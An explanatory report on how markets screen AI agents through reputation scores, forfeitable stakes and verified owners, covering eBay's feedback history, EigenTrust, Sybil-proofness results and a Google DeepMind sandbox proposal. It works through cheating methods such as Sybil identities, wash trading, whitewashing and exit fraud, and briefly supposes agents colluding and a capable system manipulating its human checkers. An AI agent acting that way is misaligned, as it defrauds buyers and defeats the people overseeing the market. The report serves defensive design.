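# Reputation and staked trust among AI agents: admission to markets and how it is manipulated

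## How a market can screen AI agents it does not know

AI agents are software systems built on AI models that act with little human review, for example by buying or selling a service. Many now trade on open networks that anyone can join. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 66 million payments on the largest such network between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent. Buyers and providers often have no history together, and two old devices, reputation and stakes, help such strangers trade. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that others use to decide whether to deal with it and on what terms. A stake, or bond, is money that an agent deposits and can lose if someone finds that it misbehaved. Taking some or all of that deposit as a penalty is called slashing.

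An agent that plans shipments for a furniture importer might need today's price for moving a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam. A directory lists two providers, both unknown to the agent. Each offers to supply the current market rate for one cent, and their descriptions are nearly identical. These descriptions are weak evidence, because anyone can list a service under any description. In this case, one provider pays for a live feed from freight brokers, while the other has a language model make up plausible figures.

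The importer's agent cannot tell a sound provider from an unsound one before it pays. Suppose a correct rate is worth two cents to the importer and a wrong one nothing. At a price of one cent, the importer gains on average only if more than half of such providers are sound. If buyers suspect that fewer are, they stop buying or offer less, and the provider with the expensive feed is the first to lose money. Good sellers then leave the market because buyers cannot judge quality in advance, which economists call adverse selection.

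Suppose the agent happens to pick the provider with the real feed. After a month of accurate rates, that provider could cancel the feed, return last month's numbers and keep charging. Economists call this moral hazard, and better information about a seller's quality on the first day does not prevent it. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, estimated the size of the two problems. In May 2008 the auction site eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, a change meant to end retaliation against buyers who complained, and quality on the site improved. The researchers attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers improving their service.

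### What a record and a deposit each do

A reputation score can be as simple as the share of jobs that went well. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use a more careful one in their simulated labour market for AI agents. Each job earns a quality mark y between 0 and 1. The market keeps two running totals for every agent, r for good work and s for bad, and updates them after each job:

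r ← λr + y  and  s ← λs + (1 − y)

The factor λ is below 1, so old jobs gradually fade. The public score is then

R = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W)

where a is the score of a newcomer and W sets how much evidence it takes to move away from it. Take λ = 0.85 and W = 1, the values in one of their simulations, and assume a newcomer's score of 0.5. Ten perfect jobs lift an agent to 0.92. A complete failure on the next job drops it to 0.77, and four failures in a row bring it down to 0.47.

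A score like this helps with adverse selection because past quality roughly predicts future quality. It helps with moral hazard because a provider that cancels its feed saves money this week but loses customers afterwards, though the deterrent is weak if the provider has few future sales to lose. A single score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of agents that can abandon their identities, therefore tracks a reputation's level and maturity separately, because a score of 0.92 after ten jobs should win less business than the same score after ten thousand.

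A stake does not depend on future sales. If the freight provider has deposited $50, selling invented rates can cost it $50 even if it never plans to sell again. The deposit also sorts providers at the door. One that knows its figures are invented expects to lose the money and has a reason to stay away, while one with a real feed gives up only the use of $50 for a time. (How large the deposit must be, given what an agent could steal, is a question that Gatta and colleagues work out formally.)

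Ramji and colleagues point out that stakes lock up capital and that both sides must agree on the arrangement before they trade. Someone must also establish that the rates were invented. Hiring a third party to evaluate the work can carry a minimum charge of $1, a hundred times the price of a one-cent purchase. Stakes therefore seem better suited to large jobs, or to covering thousands of small ones at once.

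*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong that lists six bases for trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Proof is the strongest where it is available. If the importer's agent could check the freight rate itself, the seller's identity would hardly matter.

### Blockchains, wallets and x402

Much of this trade settles on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and extend by common rules, so no single operator can quietly rewrite it. A wallet is software that holds the secret keys to addresses on the ledger. Whoever has the key to an address can spend the money there, and anyone can create another address in a moment without proving their identity. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds and moves money according to its code. It is well suited to holding a stake because both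 sides can read the rules for refund and slashing beforehand.

Each transaction carries a fee, called gas, for processing it. The fee can be small. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the median cost of posting a rating to a public agent registry is $0.055 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $0.0042 on BNB Chain, a cheaper one. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to one unit of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar, so that a price set at one cent stays worth one cent.

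x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web service within the web request, usually in stablecoins. It launched in May 2025, and Coinbase's *Introducing x402 Bazaar* explains the name: the protocol revives a status code, 402 or "Payment Required", that web developers had long left unused. The importer's agent asks the provider's server for the freight rate. The server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent repeats the request, now with a signed authorisation to pay, and an intermediary known as a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain. Nobody opens an account or fills in a checkout form. The payment proves that money moved. It is no evidence that the freight rate was right.

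### Ranking, admission and rising limits

The mildest way for a market to use providers' records is to rank the providers and let the buyer choose. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company behind x402, does this in its directory. A search returns at most 20 services, ordered by relevance to the query and by a quality measure that includes recent call volume, the number of different payers and the completeness of the listing. A service that passes a technical check becomes eligible for listing after one settled payment. Coinbase also features a hand-picked selection, separately from the ranking. Because a ranking excludes nobody, it helps honest newcomers and sellers of invented rates equally.

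A stricter method, reputation-gated access, admits an agent to a market, task or spending limit only if its reputation passes a threshold. Abba Baba, a marketplace for agents, requires agents to score at least 10 on a test network before they can use the network where it settles real payments. Agents with lower scores get an error message. Virtuals Protocol, which runs another agent marketplace, adds human review. According to Print Money Lab's *ACP Agent* (2026), one developer's account of the process, a new agent can take only practice jobs that ordinary customers never see. After it completes at least ten successfully, three of them in a row, its developer submits recordings for the Virtuals team to approve. *ACP Agent* reports 59 approved agents serving more than 50,000 users.

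Practice jobs are a reasonable filter for software that does not work. They are much weaker evidence about moral hazard, since a provider has little to gain by cheating when no real money is at stake. The case for still having some admission check rests on how much harmful material open systems let in. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, cites researchers who found that 12% to 20% of the "skills" (add-ons that extend what an agent can do) in public repositories were intentionally harmful. He concludes that if filters cannot catch the harmful skills, the alternative is to admit only what people know to be trustworthy. Riley has an interest in this conclusion because he runs an organisation that operates a trust registry, but the figures are hard to dismiss. Admitting only what is already trusted puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they need a record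 to enter the market but can only build one inside it.

A market can ease that dilemma by letting newcomers trade in small amounts and raising the limit as their record grows. The limit also caps what a buyer can lose, which the other two methods do not do. *AgentValve* stresses that a score alone sets no such cap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes "graduated authority", under which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. It treats reputation as a public history and trust as a private threshold that each buyer sets for the task. The importer might let its agent spend $1 a day with a new freight provider and $20 a day after a hundred rates that matched the invoices. If the provider starts cheating on the second day, the importer loses only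 a dollar or two. Rising limits also create a problem that is central to Gatta and colleagues' model, because the reputation that gives an agent a reason to stay honest also brings it more money to steal.

### What changes when the traders are software

Shops and freelancers cheat too, and eBay had to cope with strangers long before there were AI agents. Software mostly changes what cheating costs.

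A new identity costs an AI agent almost nothing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, observes that in open environments there may be no party with the authority to issue identities to everyone. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents, but people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. An agent that cheats can therefore use another name in its next deal.

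A human freelancer can take on only so much work, however good their record. Chiu and colleagues note that an AI agent can run on many jobs at once, and in their simulation agents with top reputations took a disproportionate share of the work once the market allowed them to do so. Because agents are easy to copy, a cheat can also run buyers, sellers and reviewers from a single program.

An agent can keep its name while the model behind it changes. An agent combines a base model, a set of tools and a scaffold, which is the software that directs the model and connects it to the tools. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) compared such combinations and found that the best one for phone tasks was not the best for payments; the two differed in both scaffold and model. A provider could therefore earn a good score with an expensive model, switch to a cheap one overnight and keep the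 score. This risk is inferred from how agents are built, and no one has measured such fraud. If the system gives old evidence less weight, as λ does in the formula above, the score would eventually fall, but only after some buyers had paid for bad work.

Finally, an agent's principal may be unknown. The principal is the person or organisation that owns or controls the agent and could be held to account for it. A conventional business that cheats may face a lawsuit as well as bad reviews, but when an agent with no known principal cheats, its victims have only a wallet address to go on. Even ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard with public registries for agents' identity, reputation and validation, gives an agent a lasting identifier without necessarily tying it to a verified owner.

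### How cheats attack scores and deposits

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities that appear independent, to gain influence or fake support. For example, the seller of invented freight rates might register forty agents to praise its service. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found suspected Sybil reviews inflating scores in the ERC-8004 registry. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Owning 88 agents is not fraud, but they become useful for fraud when a market counts them as 88 separate opinions. A $50 deposit per identity would force the freight seller to tie up $2,000 for its forty reviewers, although it would get the money back if nobody caught them.

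Wash trading creates a false record of business by moving payments between accounts that one party controls. The seller gives its forty wallets some stablecoins, has each one buy freight rates from its own service, and then sends the money round again. Ramji and colleagues note that such a loop costs the attacker only network fees, because the attacker keeps the payments. Directories that rank by sales or number of customers are the obvious target.

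Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. After four failures in a row, the seller closes its account and opens another under a new name the same afternoon. With the numbers above, this raises its score from 0.47 back to 0.5, and the incentive to do it grows with each further failure. A market can reduce whitewashing by giving newcomers a lower starting score, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

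Exit fraud means building a good reputation and then using it for one large theft or betrayal. For example, a seller supplies a thousand accurate rates at a cent each, earning $10 and a flawless record. It then takes a $2,000 prepayment for a year of data and disappears. At a cent each, it would have needed 200,000 sales to earn as much.

Cheats can also lower a rival's score with false complaints. The seller's forty agents could report that the provider with the real feed returned wrong prices. At the BNB Chain fee given in *AgentValve*, a hundred such complaints would cost about 42 cents. A stake can make this attack worse, because if a false complaint convinces whoever judges disputes, the rival loses its deposit as well as its reputation.

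That judge can also be captured, meaning that a party controls scores, admission or penalties and uses that control for its own benefit. For example, the company that runs the directory also sells freight data, and it ranks its own feed above both providers. Outsiders can capture the judge too. Reid and colleagues describe how colluding agents could shape the reputation pools that newcomers consult, so that an arrangement in the colluders' favour looks like the normal state of the market. A buyer can guard against a dishonest provider by checking its record, but that does not help when the dishonest party keeps the records.

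## eBay and EigenTrust: what earlier reputation systems showed

eBay has collected feedback on its traders since 1996. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, trace how the rules changed. At first any member could post an opinion about any other, and around 2000 the company restricted feedback to people who had actually traded. After an auction, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of text. A member's score was the number of distinct users who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. Because the score counted distinct users, one friendly customer could not push it up by buying fifty times.

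Every eBay listing showed the seller's score. Sellers needed a good score more than buyers did, because buyers normally paid first and then waited for the goods. A new member started at zero, with a sunglasses icon beside the name for the first 30 days. Anyone with a bad record could return to zero by registering again.

### What a good score was worth

It is hard to tell from ordinary sales how much a seller's score matters, because sellers with high scores also tend to write better listings, answer questions faster and stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, addressed this problem by having one seller trade under eight names. John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer and one of the co-authors, had a score above 2,000 with one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and sorted postcards into 200 closely matched pairs of lots.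 He randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established account and the other to a new one. The two lots ran in different weeks with the same starting price and the same information, but their layouts differed enough that bidders would not suspect a common owner.

Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 on the median price of $14.99. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 19%. Listings under the established name sold 63% of the time, compared with 56% under the new names. Some of the premium may have come from old customers who knew the dealer. People who had previously left him feedback made up 24% of the bidder-and-lot combinations under the established name and 11% under the new ones.

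The new accounts each collected between 4 and 17 positive ratings during the experiment, with no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Negative ratings had no measurable effect either. The researchers used fictitious buyers to purchase lots from three of the new accounts and leave one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. In 35 further matched pairs, the sellers with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and the prices showed no clear pattern.

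Buyers had good reason to care about such complaints. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and one earlier blemish received a neutral or negative rating on 2.5% of their next sales, compared with 0.7% for sellers with a clean record. But the listing showed only the net score, which one complaint barely changed, and Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders never clicked through to the details. In support, they cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negatives began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

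A premium of $1.23 a sale is also a modest reward for honesty. A seller would need about 400 typical sales to earn as much from a good reputation as from stealing $500 once. The experiment did not measure how much sellers could steal or how often, so it does not establish whether the premium was large enough to keep them honest.

### Retaliation and the redesign of 2007

The score also depended on buyers' willingness to complain, and sellers could retaliate with negative feedback of their own. Bolton and colleagues analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers left feedback 87% of the time when the buyer had already done so, and 51% of the time when the buyer had not. The rank correlation between the two ratings (where 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.88 when the seller went second and 0.35 when the buyer did. In more than 85% of the cases where both ratings were bad,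 the seller's came second. Sellers who answered a negative rating with another typically did so within a day.

A buyer had reason to fear this, because eBay added ratings from buying and selling into one score, and about 65% of traders both bought and sold. A seller who answered with a negative rating also gained something to bargain with, since eBay removed ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) later tested that withdrawal option in laboratory markets. The option was meant to help traders settle disputes, but it led them to distort their feedback strategically and made them less trusting and less trustworthy when they traded.

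Fear of retaliation probably kept eBay buyers from reporting many bad experiences. Sellers received negative feedback only about 1% of the time, but Dellarocas and Wood, using a model that accounted for buyers who left no feedback, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions. Reciprocity also had a benefit, because sellers who promised to return positive feedback led buyers to rate many satisfactory trades they would otherwise have left unrated.

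Bolton and colleagues compared two fixes. The first kept both ratings hidden until both sides had submitted them or the deadline had passed. RentACoder, a market for programming jobs, made this change in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers also received fewer ratings. The second fix kept the old system and added a detailed seller rating, which only buyers gave and which sellers could not trace to individual buyers.

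To compare detailed and hidden ratings under equal conditions, the researchers ran markets with 192 students over 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a good, and the seller then chose how much of its quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. Under the old rules, traders captured 47% of the possible gains from trade. Detailed ratings raised that figure by 27%. Hidden ratings raised it by 16%, a difference that could have been due to chance. They also cut the share of buyers who left feedback from about 80% to 68%. eBay introduced detailed ratings in spring 2007. A year later it stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, the change that Hui and colleagues studied.

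In all three versions of the experiment, quality and prices fell towards zero in the last rounds, when sellers had no future sales to protect. Better ratings did not prevent this. Exit fraud exploits the same weakness, but in a real market only the seller knows which sale will be the last.

### Why honest newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that when names are free, even a well-designed market needs some penalty for newcomers, such as the lower prices that Swanson's new accounts earned. If the market treats newcomers as well as traders with a clean record, a cheat loses nothing by whitewashing.

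In their model, traders meet at random in each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. After every round, a fraction α of the traders leave for good and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a trader can take a new name for free.

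If traders could not change names, cooperation would be easy to sustain. Traders would cheat only those who had broken the rules in the previous round, and the prospect of being cheated would deter everyone from breaking them. If they can change names freely, an offender can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The traders could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, which would deter everyone in theory. In practice, one mistake or one malicious participant would end cooperation across the whole market.

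What does work is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Established traders cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will later be established themselves. Let q be the probability that an established trader cheats a newcomer. In a large market where mistakes are rare, the dues just deter whitewashing when

1 = (1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α]

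The left side is what an established trader gains by cheating once, 2 points instead of 1. The right side is what it expects to lose by returning under a new name. It is still in the market next round with probability 1 − α. As a newcomer, it would then meet an established trader with probability 1 − α, and if that trader cheated, it would get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. With probability α it would meet another newcomer, and would miss the extra point it could have gained by cheating that newcomer under its old name.

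In a market where a tenth of the traders are new each round, the equation gives q = 0.58, so a newcomer has about a 53% chance of being cheated in its first round. Compared with mutual cooperation, the cheated newcomer loses 2 points and the established trader gains 1, a net loss of 1 point for the pair. Across the market, the loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, or 5.3%. With a fifth of the traders new each round, it is 11%. Honest newcomers are cheated too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

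Friedman and Resnick then proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large market where a few traders make mistakes. Their proof also implies that starting newcomers on small trades wastes more than making them pay established traders, because the payments at least benefit someone. This counts somewhat against the rising trade limits that some agent markets use. But every trade in the model is the same size, so the model leaves out the main advantage of such limits.

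Newcomers to eBay faced milder disadvantages. Buyers paid new sellers less, and sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to spare newcomers. The first is an entry fee for each name. If returning under a new name costs enough, the market can trust newcomers from the start, and the fee itself is a transfer of money, so it wastes nothing. The difficulty is that people differ in how much a given fee hurts. In one of their examples, rich traders feel a payment only a hundredth as strongly as poor ones. With a tenth of the traders leaving each round, a fee would have to be about 111 points to deter a rich cheat, while a poor trader can expect to earn at most 10 points in its whole time on the market. The poor stay away, or the fee is too low to stop the rich. (Friedman and Resnick mention a forfeitable bond as an alternative.)

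The second remedy is a name that its owner cannot replace. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and gives them only one such name for each market. People can still trade under ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion, so honest traders choose the irreplaceable kind. In the model, this restores full cooperation without excluding the poor.

An intermediary can certify a trader's identifier without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick explain this technique, called a blind signature, using an envelope and carbon paper. The trader writes a new identifier on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this person has never applied before. It then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside. If the trader uses the identifier immediately,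 the intermediary could still guess the owner from the timing, so waiting a while is safer.

The drawback of this remedy is that everyone must trust an intermediary to verify each participant's real identity and refuse second applications. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to identify the principal behind each agent, and Reid and colleagues note that open networks may lack the common issuer this requires. An honest owner who lost the secret key to such a name also could not replace it, unless the intermediary made exceptions that cheats could exploit.

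### How EigenTrust weighs each rating by its source

eBay gave every user's rating the same weight. That was tolerable while each rating required a completed auction, but where identities and transactions cost almost nothing, it invites Sybil attacks. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed another approach in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some participants passed off fake files as real ones. Their algorithm, EigenTrust, gives more weight to ratings from participants who are themselves trusted.

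This sounds circular, and the algorithm resolves it by repeating one calculation until the scores settle:

t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + a p

Here t is the list of all peers' trust scores, which add up to 1. C is a table of ratings, where c_ij is the share of its trust that peer i places in peer j. To calculate these shares, each peer subtracts its bad experiences with every other peer from its good ones, sets negative results to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. The scaling prevents a peer from gaining influence by inflating its ratings. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so Cᵀt adds up the trust each peer receives, weighted by the current scores of the peers who give it. The list p contains the peers the system trusts from the outset, and a is the share of all trust that returns to them in every round. Kamvar and colleagues suggested using a network's designers and earliest users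 as the pre-trusted peers.

Suppose there are four peers, A, B, C and D. A splits its trust equally between B and C. B and D trust only A. C splits its trust between A and D, because D has sent it some good files. A is the only pre-trusted peer, and a = 0.2.

The calculation starts with all trust at A. In the first round, 80% of it moves along A's ratings, 0.4 to B and 0.4 to C, and the other 0.2 returns to A as the pre-trusted peer. In the second round, B passes 0.32 to A, while C passes 0.16 each to A and D. A passes 0.08 each to B and C, and again receives the 0.2 that returns to the pre-trusted peer. A now has 0.68, D has 0.16, and B and C have 0.08 each. The scores swing less and less, and settle at 0.51 for A, 0.20 each for B and C, and 0.08 for D.

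Now D turns out to be a cheat. It registers two more identities, E and F, directs all of its trust to them, and has them direct all of theirs back to D. Nobody else changes their ratings. How much D gains depends on where the returning trust goes:

| Which peers the system trusts from the outset | D's share before the attack | Share of D, E and F afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 11% | 100% |
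| Every identity equally (a = 0.2) | 14% | 68% |
| Only A (a = 0.2) | 8% | 31% |

With no pre-trusted peers, trust enters D's group through C and never leaves. The three honest peers lose a quarter of their combined trust every two rounds and have less than 3% of the total after twenty rounds. If the returning trust is spread over every identity, each new Sybil also brings the group another share. With 96 Sybils instead of two, D's group would hold 98% of the trust.

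When only A is pre-trusted, the group's share stays at 31% however many Sybils D adds. The group can only circulate the trust that comes in through C, and a fifth of that returns to A each round. D's own score still rises from 0.08 to 0.17, while B and C drop to 0.15 each, so D now outranks two honest peers. D needed C's trust to begin with, but it could earn that by sharing a few real files.

The protection also depends entirely on who chooses the pre-trusted peers. If the operator had named D instead of A, D's group would have ended up with all of the trust. This is the simplest form of capture, because one line in the settings decides the ranking. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that EigenTrust is not fully distributed because it relies on pre-trusted agents.

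### A cheat can copy the whole network

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no reputation function can be symmetric, non-trivial and Sybil-proof at once. A symmetric function computes scores only from the pattern of ratings and ignores who the participants are, so renaming everyone would leave the scores unchanged. A function is non-trivial if it does not simply give everyone the same score, and Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their standing by adding false identities. A non-trivial function that resists Sybils must therefore favour some participants in advance.

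Before the attack, A has the highest score of the four peers and D has the lowest. D registers four new identities, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and has them rate one another exactly as A, B, C and D do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A and A′ have the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. D therefore controls an identity that scores as high as the top peer.

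This defeats every symmetric formula, because the cheat can copy the ratings it sees without understanding how the formula works. Many agent registries publish their ratings on a blockchain, where anyone can read and copy them. Copying the six ratings in the example would cost about two and a half cents at the BNB Chain fee that *AgentValve* reports. Copying all of a large network would cost more, but a cheat rarely needs to outrank everyone.

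The theorem doesn't cover EigenTrust with A as its pre-trusted peer, because p selects A by identity. No trust reaches A′, since neither A nor anyone A trusts has rated it. In the version that spreads returning trust equally, A and A′ would get equal scores.

### Scores from one participant's viewpoint

If everybody uses the same pre-trusted peers, each participant still has a single score that all buyers share, called a global score. Each buyer can instead compute its own scores, starting from sellers it has dealt with and following their ratings outward. The buyer then has the role that A had above. These personalised scores are asymmetric, and a copied network gets no trust from a buyer unless a chain of ratings connects the buyer to it. Cheng and Friedman found conditions under which asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. Max-flow ratings, which limit a seller's score to the amount of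 trust that can reach it from the buyer through the network, meet those conditions.

Personalised scores are less convenient than global ones. A marketplace cannot publish one ranking for all its customers, because two buyers may see very different scores for the same seller. A new buyer has no experience of its own and must rely on someone else's scores, which brings back the problem of deciding whom to trust.

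Stannat and colleagues also show that Cheng and Friedman's standard leaves out an important kind of attack. Under that standard, an attack succeeds only if a single false identity does better than the attacker did alone, so what all the identities gain together is ignored. For example, in a network whose members work for one another and favour those who have contributed, D does one hour of work for a member, who gives it a max-flow score of 1. D then registers forty Sybils, each of which claims to have done an hour of work for D. The trust that can flow from the member through D to any one Sybil is 1, so none of them outscores D and the attack fails by that standard. But D now has forty more accounts with a score of 1, and can use each to ask for an hour of work in return.

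Stannat and colleagues compare an attacker's total gain with the honest work it has done, and call an attack strongly beneficial if that ratio can grow without limit. Using this measure, they found a mistake in a 2011 impossibility result by Seuken and Parkes, who had argued that any personalised mechanism with three reasonable-sounding properties allows unlimited gains without any work. The proof overlooked the real work that the attacker must first do for an honest member. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction when Stannat and colleagues wrote to them.

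The corrected result is still discouraging. An attacker can make unlimited gains from a fixed amount of honest work if the mechanism meets these conditions:

- members with no transactions do not affect anyone's score;
- relabelling the other members does not change the scores that a given member computes;
- any chain of reported work that connects a member to the scorer earns it a positive score;
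- adding another Sybil alongside the existing ones does not lower their scores.

The last condition is the one that lets D's forty accounts add up, and several published mechanisms satisfy it.

Stannat and colleagues then reverse these conditions to find what is enough for safety. A member may have a positive score only if a chain of transactions links it to the scorer. The combined score of any number of Sybils placed side by side behind an attacker must not exceed what one of them would get alone. The total for a chain of Sybils, each vouching for the next, must stay finite. An extra path to a member must not add more than it would be worth alone, and trust passed along a path must not exceed its weakest link. Under these five conditions, no attack is strongly beneficial in terms of reputation scores, even if the attacker does honest work through several identities.

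With this protection, an honest member who works for the same partner as many others looks like one of forty Sybils, so it gets a lower score than it has earned. This weakens the reward for cooperating. The guarantee also rules out only unlimited gains, so it could still let an attacker receive ten hours of work for every hour it contributes.

Capping scores does not always limit what an attacker can take. Personalised PageRank, which works like EigenTrust with the buyer as the only pre-trusted peer, never gives anyone a score above 1. Yet Stannat and colleagues cite work by Liu and others showing that an attacker can obtain unlimited work with only one Sybil and two very large reported transactions, one in each direction. D used nearly the same trick in the four-peer example. It raised its score to only 0.17, but this still put it ahead of B and C, so members who always serve the highest-ranked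 applicant would choose D over both every time.

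## Google DeepMind's proposal: verified owners, reputation and forfeitable bonds

A scoring formula can limit what false identities gain, but it cannot reveal who controls them. Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names address this directly, provided that a trusted intermediary checks each trader's identity. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a market for AI agents that combines a similar identity check at entry with reputation, forfeitable bonds and rapid exclusion.

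Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They think it could first emerge from many limited agents that combine their skills, which they call patchwork AGI. In their example, no single agent can produce a financial report, so one coordinates the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures and a fourth analyses the trends. Most safety research instead assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

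Cost is one reason to expect such groups. A top model is too expensive for most routine tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents. Shared communication protocols let these agents find and hire one another. If nobody sets out to build the combined system, its abilities may go untested and unnoticed. Agents in a group can also collude, and it is hard to work out which of them was responsible for a failure.

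Tomašev and colleagues do not estimate how likely patchwork AGI is, and they designed their framework for a future network larger than today's. The case for their entry checks doesn't depend on patchwork AGI emerging, because markets for ordinary agents also have to screen unknown participants.

Tomašev and colleagues prefer to run the market in a permeable sandbox, an environment whose operators define and monitor every channel in and out. A completely sealed sandbox would be safest, but agents in it could do little useful work. In the permeable version, agents get outside data through approved interfaces, and a person confirms payments and other outputs before they affect the real world. However, it would not be worth paying a person to approve one-cent purchases, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that human checks may become infeasible at high volumes. A capable system might also manipulate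 the people who do the checking.

### One agent at the gate

Suppose the seller of invented freight rates applies to join. Its agent needs an unforgeable identifier, such as a public key, which the market lists in a central, tamper-proof directory. The agent signs messages with the matching secret key so that others can confirm it is the same agent each time. The market also verifies the legal identity of the agent's owner and links it to the key. The agent can't join without this link, which also extends to any agents it helps to create.

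The market then tracks the agent's reputation with a score, which Tomašev and colleagues say must reflect past performance and resist Sybils and manipulation. Cheng and Friedman proved that no formula can do this from the pattern of ratings alone. Verifying owners adds the missing information, because every account in a copied network would trace back to one owner. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest searching the market's transactions for circular payments, which could expose a seller that pays itself through forty wallets.

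Once the seller has a good record, it may want larger jobs, such as supplying a year of freight data for a $2,000 prepayment. Before it accepts a high-consequence task, it must deposit a bond, which a smart contract holds in escrow. If an independent AI overseer finds that the seller acted maliciously or negligently, the contract pays the bond to the victim or to an insurance pool.

A single wrong rate could be an honest mistake, so the overseer would need to know how the agent arrived at it to recognise negligence. The proposed market's permanent record of agents' decisions would help. Tomašev and colleagues also want independent bodies to supply the AI judges that evaluate completed contracts, with safeguards against manipulation. The overseer should be independent and protected from manipulation for the same reasons.

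If the overseer finds that the seller invented its rates, the market quickly excludes the agent. It can revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its stake and flag its entire transaction history for investigation.

Much of this gate consists of requirements whose design is still open:

| Part of the gate | What the proposal specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A key in a central directory, linked to a verified legal owner before entry | Who verifies owners, on what evidence and at whose expense |
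| Reputation | A score that reflects past performance and resists manipulation | The formula, the threshold for access and the treatment of newcomers |
| Bond | A deposit in escrow, forfeited after an AI overseer's finding | Which tasks need one, and how large it must be to outweigh the gain from cheating |
| Exclusion | A rapid, automated response to a breach | The standard of proof, any appeal, and whether a ban covers the owner |

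If a market's ban revokes only one agent's key, whitewashing still works because the owner can register another agent and start again. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice".

### Counting owners instead of agents

Reid and colleagues arrive at the same link between agents and owners by analyzing a Sybil attack they call manufacturing a trusted counterparty. One agent's many identities vouch for one another, and their false praise obscures a real customer's warning. The attack works because the system treats the number of endorsers as evidence and cannot detect their common source.

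Google DeepMind proposes binding each agent to a verified principal, so that the reputation system can detect when endorsements all come from one principal and disregard them. This works only if whoever calculates the score can see the link. A market that keeps its owners' names private could still trace a culprit after a fraud, but buyers who calculate their own scores would continue to count forty endorsements from one owner as forty separate opinions.

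Reid and colleagues also propose proof of personhood, which gives each human principal at most one basic credential. Existing methods rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and are not easy to scale. Even if identities were perfectly bound to people, reputations would still be skewed, because language models that summarise other agents' experiences tend to give praise more weight than criticism. A platform would have to reward negative reports to correct this. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no deployed reputation system that both resisted Sybils and dealt with this bias.

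### Know-your-agent checks

Several companies already sell "know-your-agent" checks, which connect agents to people and are named after the know-your-customer checks banks use to verify clients. Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* (2026) describes one. Shufti, a verification company, links each agent to a person or business whose identity it has checked, and issues an expiring credential that it can revoke. That person or business sets a mandate of permitted actions and spending limits. If the agent requests something outside the mandate, the person responsible must take a selfie to prove they are present. Shufti also gives every agent a trust score.

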